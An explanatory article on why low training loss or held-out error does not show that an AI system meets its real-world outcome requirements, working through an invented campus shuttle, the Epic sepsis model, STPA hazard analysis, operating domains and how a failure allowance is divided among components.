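# Validating AI systems against outcome specifications rather than training loss: systems-engineering methods

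## What training loss measures and what validation asks

Developers train most current AI systems by adjusting a model step by step to reduce its training loss, which is usually its average error over the training examples. Whether the system then does its job where people use it is a separate question. Engineers who build aircraft, railway signals and medical devices answer it through validation, which means checking that a system does what its users, and the other people it affects, need in its real setting. This check needs a standard, such as an outcome specification, which is a testable statement of what must and must not happen in the world when people use the system, under which conditions and how reliably.

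Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle across its campus at up to 5 metres per second, about the speed of a cyclist. The shuttle has brakes, a camera with a pedestrian detector (a model trained on labelled images), and a planner that uses the detector's output to choose a path and speed. The university requires that the shuttle come within 1 metre of a crossing pedestrian in no more than 1 of 10,000 encounters, and that the evidence show this with 95% confidence. The confidence level means a shuttle that exceeds the limit may have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The requirement does not refer to images, labels or loss.

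### How developers train a model

Training the detector starts with examples. In supervised learning, people pair each input with the right output, the label, which here means pairing an image with "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Given an image, it produces a probability for each label. A loss function condenses all these probabilities into one number, and for classification the usual choice is the average cross-entropy:

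$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here N is the number of examples, θ the parameters, x_i the i-th image, y_i its label, and p_θ(y_i | x_i) the probability the model assigns to that label. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. A detector that must also locate people in the image needs further terms for missed objects and position errors.

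The computer then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with batch after batch of examples. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and training rarely brings the loss to zero, as the US National Academies explain in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

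A low training loss may mean only that the model has fitted the peculiarities of its training images. Developers therefore keep some data out of training and measure the held-out error, which is the error on data from the same source that the model has not seen. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes the usual practice of splitting the labelled data three ways. Developers use a training set to fit the parameters, a "validation set" to tune settings such as the number of layers or the size of each update step, and a test set to assess the result. Held-out error is useful for choosing between models. But the National Academies committee warns that even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee good performance on new images after deployment, and the statistical bounds that do exist rest on assumptions that do not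 hold in practice.

### How systems engineers build and check a system

Systems engineers start from the stakeholders, the people who will use a system, pay for it or live with it. They write down what those people need, turn the needs into requirements for the whole system, and divide the requirements among the parts. After building the parts they put them together level by level, an activity they call integration, and check each level against what they wrote for it. Drawn as a diagram, the writing runs down one arm of a V and the checking runs up the other, hence the name V-model. A diagram in symposium slides of the International Council on Systems Engineering, INCOSE (2011), runs from stakeholders' needs down to component specifications and back up to the delivered system. For the invented shuttle, a short version would look like this:

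| Level | Going down: what engineers write | Going up: what they check |
|---|---|---|
| Need | People can cross the campus safely; at most 1 in 10,000 encounters closer than 1 metre | Validation of the whole shuttle on the campus |
| System requirements | The shuttle shall stop for a pedestrian in its path | Verification of the assembled shuttle |
| Component specifications | What the detector, the planner and the brakes shall each do | Verification of each part |

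Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. NASA's engineering handbook says that verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done". Verification covers every "shall" statement in the requirements, whereas validation is done for customers and users and concerns the intended environment. Both are necessary because people make mistakes when they turn needs into requirements. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* explains that a system can pass every verification check and still fail its users if the requirements did not capture what they needed. The invented shuttle might stop for every pedestrian "in its path", as the requirement says, and still brush past one who steps into the path a second later.

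The boundary between verification and validation is not quite fixed. *System Validation*, an article by Faisandier and Adcock in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK, an online reference work), treats comparing a system with its design as verification and comparing it with the system requirements as part of validation. NASA would call much of the second comparison verification. The difference matters when reading a certificate or contract, but less for the logic, since both accounts end with checking whether the system meets stakeholders' needs in its real environment.

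Faisandier and Adcock list reading the V as a timetable, with validation at the end, among the common mistakes. A single check on a complete, complex system would reveal that something is wrong without revealing the cause, so engineers validate the needs, the requirements and the parts along the way. NASA likewise has teams validate in each development phase, using models of the product if it does not exist yet. Because a system that complies in one environment may stop complying in another, Faisandier and Adcock would treat no result as definitive until the integrated system runs in its real operational environment.

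A machine-learning component does not change this scheme in principle. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, treats it as one more subsystem, keeps the same definitions of verification and validation, and lists what makes the work harder. ISO/IEC (2025) are more guarded, writing in a final draft of a technical specification only that "some AI systems" can be verified against specifications and validated against users' needs.

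### The other meaning of "validation"

Machine-learning developers use the word "validation" differently. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a validation set guides the choice of settings and design, and it usually comes from the same domain as the training data. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) adopts a broader definition, the most popular in the field, under which a model is valid if it keeps performing well on new, independent data from the population of interest. Both senses concern performance on data. If a developer of the hypothetical shuttle reports that "the detector has been validated", they may mean only that someone tuned its settings on 5,000 spare images.

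The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, addresses confusion over the word "validation" in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It observes that AI developers often use the word for data curation or model tuning, and asks manufacturers to avoid that use in their submissions. The FDA uses it to mean objective evidence that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific intended use, a definition taken from the device regulations in force at the time. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

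### Four differences

Held-out error measures a model's performance, while validation concerns the system that contains the model. In the invented shuttle, the detector may find a pedestrian in good time but the brakes may respond too late. The detector may also miss a pedestrian for a single frame without consequence because the planner has already slowed the shuttle down. The detector's error would not show that the first case was a near miss or that the second was harmless.

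Conventional components have a written functional specification. According to the National Academies committee, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) describe the same contrast as one between deductive development from requirements and inductive development from data. They suggest that a specification of the test data could serve as a requirement for the model. Currently, developers instead split one collection of data into training and test sets, so nobody has to state separately what the model should cope with.

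In a survey that Pullum cites, engineers complained that they often cannot define the right output for each input. An outcome specification avoids part of this problem. The university can decide how close the invented shuttle may come to a person half-hidden behind a hedge, and how often, without deciding what the shuttle's detector should output for that person.

Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so they cover only the conditions that source covered. Validation concerns the operating domain, the conditions under which the system should work, which somebody has to specify. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, says that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises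 to all environments. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, adds that machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case in the areas of highest risk.

The conditions also differ in whether the system can influence them. An open-loop test uses recorded inputs, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as one in which the model's actions do not affect future states. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change its surroundings and so its later inputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a driving system faces situations an expert driver got into when it is tested in open loop, and situations it causes itself when it is tested in closed loop. Measuring the invented shuttle's detector on held-out images is an open-loop test, while letting the shuttle drive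 towards a dummy on a test track is a closed-loop test.

The team that trains a model usually also computes its held-out error, whereas Faisandier and Adcock expect validation to involve experts and people from outside the development team. NASA has a programme for independent verification and validation (IV&V) of software, and its *IV&V Services Overview* gives the IEEE's three conditions for independence: technical, managerial and financial. A colleague from another office would not meet these conditions if the same manager paid both that colleague and the developers. Independence depends on how the work is organised, so an outside team could measure held-out error too. That would give an independent check of the model's performance on held-out data, which is a narrower question than whether the system achieves its intended outcomes.

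### The accuracy gap

The best computer-vision algorithm cited by the National Academies committee classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. A common baseline for safety-critical systems, whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, is an error rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The committee judges that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap.

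The 3% error rate is thirty million times one in a billion, but that ratio deserves little weight because the first number is a share of photographs and engineers usually state the second per hour of operation. The 97.0% accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper by Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le and is the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses. Not every system has to reach 10⁻⁹, either. The tolerable risk depends on the use, and the National Academies committee says engineers, companies, regulators and the public should decide it together. It gives traffic lights as an example of a system that might need only the lowest of four standard safety levels, and fly-by-wire flight controls as one that needs the highest. Still, the difference in units would have to account for an enormous factor to close the gap, and the committee's broad conclusion seems right for the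 systems it studied.

Those systems are physical ones, such as self-driving cars, medical robots and electricity networks. The committee mostly left out chatbots and other purely digital systems, and it covered knowledge and practice up to the end of 2024. Its verdict on learning methods therefore reflects that period, and applying it to general-purpose models would require further argument.

The committee recommends designing systems that reach the required rate even though their learned parts do not, for instance by adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for cases in which camera-based recognition fails. How much such a design helps depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose the invented shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian in 3% of single images, and the planner fails to brake only after three misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the detector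 would miss the pedestrian in all three images of a given run with probability 0.03³, about 1 in 37,000. But a detector that misses someone in a dark coat at dusk will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later. If it misses all three images whenever it misses the first, the probability is 3%. Held-out accuracy on single images is 97% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a test that follows the shuttle through whole encounters.

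## Why a low loss does not show that the outcome is right

A held-out accuracy of 97% does not show whether a detector's errors occur one after another, which images they fall on, what the labels measured, or which features the detector used when it was right. Developers can therefore reduce both training loss and held-out error and still deliver a system that fails the people around it, even before the system's actions start to change its inputs.

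### Averages hide rare cases

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical shuttle compares two detectors on 10,000 held-out images, 9,900 of the campus by day and 100 of it at dusk.

| | Errors by day (9,900 images) | Errors at dusk (100 images) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (50%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| Detector B | 20 (0.2%) | 70 (70%) | 90 (0.9%) |

A developer who goes by the average picks B, which is wrong on 70% of the dusk images. Training has the same bias, because the loss is also an average. A parameter change that corrects the output for thirty daytime images but makes it wrong for twenty dusk images will usually lower the loss, so the computer makes the change. The National Academies committee describes a general tendency for learning methods to reach a low overall error partly by doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones.

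The exchange increases the total error when the rare cases become common. With the invented figures, B has the lower error rate only while dusk images make up less than about 1.5% of the total. In a winter term when 20% of the images are taken at dusk, A would be wrong on 10.4% of all images and B on 14.2%. The committee counts such a change among the causes of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the inputs it receives in use. It says developers often encounter this problem with medical imaging systems, when they train a system on a university hospital's patients and another hospital uses it for military veterans or people in rural areas.

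Reporting the error separately for day and dusk would expose the problem here and would take almost no extra work. But someone first has to recognize that dusk might matter, and the subsets shrink quickly as conditions are combined. If the test set has 100 dusk images, one in ten of those shows rain, and one in ten of the rainy ones shows a person in a dark coat, then only one image shows a dark coat in the rain at dusk.

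### The label stands in for the need

To train the shuttle's detector, annotators draw a box around each pedestrian. The National Academies committee notes that missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong class labels can all damage performance. Consistent errors are more troubling than random ones. If annotators are instructed to skip anyone more than half hidden by a hedge, a detector that ignores such people will have a lower loss than one that finds them. The same annotators labelled the held-out images under the same instructions, so finding these people counts as an error there too, and testing on those images will not reveal the problem.

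Even if the boxes were perfect, they would not contain the information the university cares about, which is how close the shuttle comes to people. A missed pedestrian 60 metres away, walking in the other direction, counts as one error, the same as a missed pedestrian 6 metres ahead.

The performance measure can also be a proxy for the actual need. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, a post from a group of US health care organisations, describes a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. The data science team judged it by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who returns above a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model passed the usual threshold, but an oversight committee found that most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return.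 Both results can hold because AUC depends only on the ranking, while the share of correct alarms also depends on how rare returns are. Staff who get ten alerts a week and see only one or two of those patients return will soon ignore the alerts. IHI doesn't report the model's AUC, so the case explains how the two measures can diverge but not by how much.

### Equal error, different models

Training data often fit many models equally well. Suppose every pedestrian in the invented shuttle's images is standing on a painted crossing, and no image shows an empty crossing. Let s be 1 if an image contains a human shape and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if it contains the white stripes. A detector could then compute its score as

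$$f_a = a\,s + (1-a)\,c$$

for any value of a between 0 and 1. Since s and c are equal in every image, all these detectors give identical outputs and have identical loss, on the training images and on held-out images from the same source. Now a person steps onto an unmarked path, so that s is 1 and c is 0. The score is a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A larger held-out set from the same source would not help, since it would only confirm more precisely that the detectors have the same error.

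D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues documented this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained models repeatedly with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which sets, for example, the parameters' starting values. The resulting models had nearly equal held-out accuracy but performed differently in stress tests, such as on pixelated photographs and on retinal images from a camera type absent from the training data. How much this difference matters in a particular clinic depends on how often such images occur there.

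If a developer validates a detector, then retrains it with another seed and gets the same held-out error, the evidence about the old detector's behaviour does not automatically apply to the new one. Cody's *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems* distinguishes a learning algorithm from the model it produces. Testing on data from the same source as the training set is a sensible way to check that the algorithm works as intended, but it does not adequately check whether a given model performs well enough across the conditions it will meet.

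### Shortcuts

In the example above, the loss was the same whether the detector relied on the human shape or the stripes. The loss can also be lower for the wrong feature. Suppose that a detector relying on the stripes is wrong in 5% of the training images, while one relying on the human shape is wrong in 10% because many of the people are blurred. The detector that relies on the stripes now has the lower error, although the university should reject it. A shortcut is a feature like the stripes, which accompanies the right answer in the data without being the reason for it.

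The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. The committee calls deep-learning systems "lazy", meaning that they learn to represent only the aspects of an image that the training task requires. If snow is enough to separate the two animals in the training photographs, the network can reach a low loss without representing the bear's body in more detail.

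A network that identifies bears by the snow around them will also do well on held-out photographs of bears in snow. To expose the shortcut, a test has to present the object and the associated feature separately, for instance with a bear on grass or, for the shuttle, a dummy on an unmarked path and a crossing with nobody on it. The committee says that testing must cover the detection of such spurious correlations. But the tester has to suspect that the network relies on a particular feature, and with images it is often hard to list the features it might be using.

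### A sepsis model in US hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the model had an AUC of 0.63, meaning it ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, while Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

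The model's alerts looked worse than its ranking of patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two emergency departments, cites earlier research in which the model caught 33% of admitted patients with sepsis at standard thresholds, and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, if 1,000 stays included 70 sepsis cases, the model would catch about 23, miss about 47 and raise about 170 false alerts.

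Part of the gap came from different definitions of the target. One of the 2021 study's authors says in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two groups defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to a health system or to patients. The timing of alerts also affected the comparison, because an alert that comes after a clinician has intervened can improve a model's statistics without helping anyone. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the Michigan team left out scores from patients whom the model flagged only after that point.

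Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from external validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The upper end matches Epic's fact sheet, so Epic's figures were attainable at some hospitals, but a hospital could not tell from the fact sheet whether it would be one of them.

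Epic has since changed both the target and the training population. The first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. The second, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, as its target, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 inpatient encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied a good deal between institutions, and most alerts were still false. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally.

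Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's tools and found a less favourable average. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the sepsis model's mean AUC in that review as 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, which is a fair objection given the newer results. The second version's improvement is what one would expect if the billing codes and the mismatch between hospitals had weakened the first version. It does not prove that they did, because the second version also uses a different kind of model and the studies covered different patients. A higher AUC also does not establish that more patients survive.

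### What loss does predict

Loss is a better guide to some other questions, and language models supply the best evidence. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage is pretraining, and its loss is the cross-entropy formula with the next token in place of the label. Over several years researchers have found that the loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computation, a regularity known as a scaling law. A common form is

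$$L(C) = L_\infty + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the amount of computation, k and α are positive constants estimated from smaller training runs, and L_∞ is a floor that no amount of computation removes. A developer can fit this curve to a series of cheap runs and forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying for it.

Lower loss has also gone with greater ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexities of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is another name for the average loss per token, and OpenAI measures it on text from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written step-by-step reasoning productively. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical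 problems.

The evaluation group METR analysed the record for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to it and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays two doubts about the measurements: OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the held-out set is small. The tokenization change came too early to explain a break in 2026. The small held-out set is harder to rule out as an explanation, though thezvi thinks the shape of the curve is unlikely to be an artefact.

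If all we know about two base models from the same laboratory is their loss, the one with the lower loss is probably more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

### Why a forecast of ability is not enough

In the invented shuttle example, the university wants to know whether close passes stay below 1 in 10,000 encounters on its campus. A forecast of general ability does not answer that narrower question, partly because nobody knows in advance which abilities come with which loss. Pachocki says the same about his own record, and he lists as one of the metric's limits that perplexity does not correspond directly to a task anyone cares about. OpenAI learned what a model at 0.76 could do in mathematics by testing it on mathematical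 problems.

Forecasts of performance on particular tasks are imprecise by the standards of safety engineering. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict how larger ones would score on eight benchmark tasks. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual score on four tasks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. That is useful for planning a training run, but the shuttle's permitted failure rate is 0.01%, and an error of 2 points would be 200 times that. Methods have advanced since 2024, but they would have to become far more precise to show whether a system meets such a requirement.

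Loss can also stay almost the same while ability changes. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this stage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

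Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper one. A team that must show a system is good enough wants a lower bound on its performance, but this one applies to general ability. A model can do well on average over many tests and still fail one stated requirement, especially a requirement about what must not happen, because a model that can do something safely may not do so every time.

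A high loss does not prove failure either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could probably do without the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its users might hardly notice, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

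### Would a better loss do?

If the plain average is the trouble, developers can change the average. They give each example a weight w_i, so that the loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Scenario weighting sets the weights by situation. If each dusk image in the earlier table counts w times as much as a daytime image, detector A has 50 + 50w weighted errors and detector B has 20 + 70w. A has fewer weighted errors when w exceeds 1.5, so even a modest weight reverses the choice of detector.

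Cost-sensitive learning sets the weights by consequence. Say that failing to brake for a pedestrian costs C_miss and braking for nothing costs C_false. If the detector gives a probability p that someone is in the path, driving on has an expected cost of p·C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false. Braking is cheaper whenever

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

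If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the shuttle should brake whenever the probability that a person is present exceeds 1%. With a detector that weighted the two errors equally, it would brake only above 50%. The 1% threshold works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate, meaning that people are present in about 1% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 1%.

These improvements are real, and a developer who knows that dusk is dangerous has little excuse for ignoring it in the loss. They work well against averages that hide poor results in one condition, provided someone has identified that condition. They can also weaken a shortcut if the developer knows about it and has images that break the correlation it relies on, such as images of people on unmarked paths. They do not correct for the person behind the hedge whom the annotators left unlabelled, and several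 different detectors can still have the same weighted loss.

Large weights can make the result depend heavily on a very small sample, as when 100 dusk images count for as much as 9,900 daytime ones. Choosing the best-scoring of many models then makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose the developer trains 20 detectors, each of which would be wrong on half of all dusk images in the long run. On 100 held-out dusk images, each will make about 50 errors, give or take 5. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring detector will make only about 41. The developer picks that detector and reports a 41% error rate, but on new dusk images it will be wrong about 50% of the time. Real detectors trained on the same data share many errors, so the effect would usually be smaller.

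New dusk images would remove this bias, but they would not correct the annotators' instructions or add a condition that everyone forgot. A developer who reuses the training weights and labels in the final check will repeat those mistakes. The university therefore needs evidence from outside the training process, such as the measured distance between the shuttle and a dummy half-hidden behind a hedge at dusk.

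## Writing the outcome specification

The outcome specification states which distances between the invented shuttle and a dummy behind a hedge count as failures, under which conditions, and how many failures the university will accept. Measuring the distance is useful only if somebody has made these decisions beforehand. It helps to start with what people stand to lose and gain, because only that can justify the numbers chosen later.

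### From losses to unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen although every part works as designed, for example because one part acts on a wrong picture of the situation. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, have analysts begin by asking stakeholders what they value and turning each answer into a loss. Losses include injuries, but also "loss of mission", meaning that the system does not deliver what people wanted it for. The university might list two:

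- L-1: someone inside or outside the shuttle is injured.
- L-2: people do not get across the campus.

A team that leaves out L-2 will probably write a specification that a parked shuttle satisfies.

The next step is to identify hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Most people whom the shuttle passes at 0.7 metres will walk on unharmed, but one of them may stumble. The designers cannot control who stumbles, but they can control how close the shuttle gets. A first list of hazards, with the related losses in brackets, could be:

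- H-1: the shuttle is less than 1 metre from a crossing pedestrian [L-1].
- H-2: the shuttle brakes so hard that standing passengers fall [L-1].
- H-3: the shuttle does not reach its next stop on time [L-2].

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming system components in hazards at this stage, because a hazard such as "brake failure" would steer the analysis away from other causes. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes "the shuttle must be at least 1 metre from any crossing pedestrian".

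The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what feedback comes back. In the invented shuttle, the planner commands the brakes and relies on the detector's reports. For each command, STPA asks about four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

| Brake command | Example for the invented shuttle | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The planner does not brake when a pedestrian steps onto the path | H-1 |
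| Given when it causes harm | The planner brakes hard for a shadow while passengers are standing | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner brakes when the pedestrian is already closer than the stopping distance | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front | H-1 |

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the context, since braking is usually right. In the last step, the analysts look for causes of the unsafe command. The detector might miss the pedestrian, or it might detect her in only every other image and the planner might discard the intermittent detections as noise. In the second case, the detector could do quite well when tested alone.

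The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues before the flight test, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Another method might have found many of them too, given the same experts and time, but the earlier reviews had clearly missed a lot. The Department also notes that the quality of the results depends heavily on the analysts, and that STPA does not directly produce probabilities. The university can therefore use STPA to identify what to limit, but needs another basis for deciding how often a close pass is tolerable.

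### The operating domain and its scenarios

The university must also say where and when the limit applies. The hypothetical shuttle's operating domain might be the mapped campus paths, at up to 5 metres per second, in daylight or under working lamps, in rain but not on ice. A narrower domain makes the safety requirement easier to meet but makes the shuttle less useful. If it stops whenever it rains, it will cause loss L-2 for much of a wet winter.

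The shuttle, or someone responsible for it, must be able to detect when it is leaving its operating domain. The National Academies committee wants systems to have an operating-domain detector and not run outside the domain. Its example is a driver-assistance system for freeways by day in good weather, which could use satellite positioning to check the location and computer vision to check for light and fog. But if the detector is a learned model, it will make mistakes too. A boundary such as "air temperature above 3 °C" is therefore easier to enforce than "no ice visible", although it describes the danger less precisely.

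The committee's process then divides the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, which is supposed to be exhaustive. A few entries for the invented shuttle might be:

| Scenario | What testers vary |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian uses a painted crossing | Walking speed, light, size of group |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a hedge | Distance at which she becomes visible, clothing, light |
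| A pedestrian starts to cross, then turns back | Where and how fast she turns |
| Nobody crosses, but a shadow looks like a person | Shape and position of the shadow, passengers standing or seated |

The last row tests for needless braking, which a catalogue of dangerous situations could easily omit. More rows come from the causes found with STPA, such as one for a pedestrian whom the detector finds only in every other image.

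No real catalogue will cover every situation in detail. Six parameters with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and there will be some situations that nobody has thought of. The committee uses the term "open worlds" for settings where a system meets new kinds of objects even inside its operating domain. It recommends that each learned component have a novelty detector, and that designers list how new objects could differ from known ones, such as in size, colour and speed. Designers can estimate the detector's error rate by keeping some known objects out of training. That estimate assumes that future new objects will resemble the held-out ones, which nobody can check before deployment. The specification therefore also needs a rule for unrecognised objects, for instance that the shuttle slows down and keeps well away from anything that might move.

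### Setting the threshold

The requirement "at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence" has no clear meaning until someone defines an encounter. Suppose the developer counts every pedestrian within 50 metres, and only one in ten crosses the shuttle's path. If the shuttle passes too close to 1 in 1,000 crossing pedestrians, the developer could then report a rate of 1 in 10,000. A stricter definition would start an encounter when a pedestrian begins to cross the planned path less than 20 metres ahead, and end it when the pedestrian has left the path.

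The university can check whether 1 in 10,000 is a sensible limit by converting it into events. With 500 encounters a day on 200 days a year, it would allow about ten close passes a year. People who walk across the campus can judge "ten a year" much better than "0.01%". If they would accept only one, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000, and the test needs roughly ten times as many encounters. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that testers have traditionally made sure a requirement was testable, but that with AI components they must also ask whether the necessary tests are feasible and affordable. If the tests are not, a slower shuttle or a smaller domain seems better than a looser limit.

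The threshold also needs to specify the conditions it applies to, because an overall rate can hide poor performance in one scenario. If 5% of encounters happen at dusk and the shuttle never passes too close by day, it could pass too close in 1 of every 500 dusk encounters and still meet the overall limit. The university could set separate limits for day and dusk, but it would need enough evidence for each.

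Some teams try to avoid choosing a number by requiring the system to be as good as a human. The Department's AI guidebook explains that this is ambiguous because the comparison could be with the best human or the average one, and with peak or typical performance. People also vary a great deal at the sort of task developers give to AI, so the baseline is uncertain.

A more tempting mistake is to choose the threshold to fit the model. Suppose an early trial of the invented shuttle suggests a rate of 1 in 6,000, and the developer proposes 1 in 5,000 as a "realistic" limit. The original limit may have been too strict, but the trial is not evidence of that, because it measured the shuttle's performance and not what pedestrians will tolerate. The AI guidebook allows for some trade-offs during development, where a system misses one threshold but exceeds its goal on another and still accomplishes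 its mission. Such a trade-off is reasonable if the shuttle gives up some punctuality for a smoother ride, but much harder to defend if it makes pedestrians worse off to benefit passengers. Writing down the limit and the reasons for it before the first trial at least makes any later change visible.

### Dividing the requirement among the parts

The developer of the invented shuttle needs to turn the university's requirement into targets for the detector, the planner and the brakes. One way is to add up the distance that the shuttle covers before it stops:

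| Contribution at 5 metres per second | Distance |
|---|---|
| Detector needs three images, 0.3 seconds | 1.5 m |
| Planner needs 0.1 seconds | 0.5 m |
| Brakes need 0.2 seconds to take hold | 1.0 m |
| Shuttle slows at 2.5 metres per second squared | 5.0 m |
| Required clearance | 1.0 m |
| Total | 9.0 m |

The detector must therefore report a crossing pedestrian at least 9 metres ahead. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the braking distance doubles and the total becomes 14 metres. If a pedestrian becomes visible only 6 metres ahead, a shuttle travelling at full speed cannot stop in time, however good its detector is. The planner has to slow the shuttle to about 3.7 metres per second on a dry path before it reaches the hedge.

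The developer can divide the permitted failure rate in a similar way. Let D, P and B be the events that the detector, the planner and the brakes miss their targets during an encounter, and let I be a close pass that occurs although all three met them. Then

$$P(\text{close pass}) \le P(D) + P(P) + P(B) + P(I)$$

This holds even if the failures tend to occur together. With a total allowance of 10 in 100,000, the developer might give the detector 5, the planner 2 and the brakes 1, and reserve 2 for I, to cover the interactions that STPA looks for. The detector's allowance is a rate per encounter, not per image.

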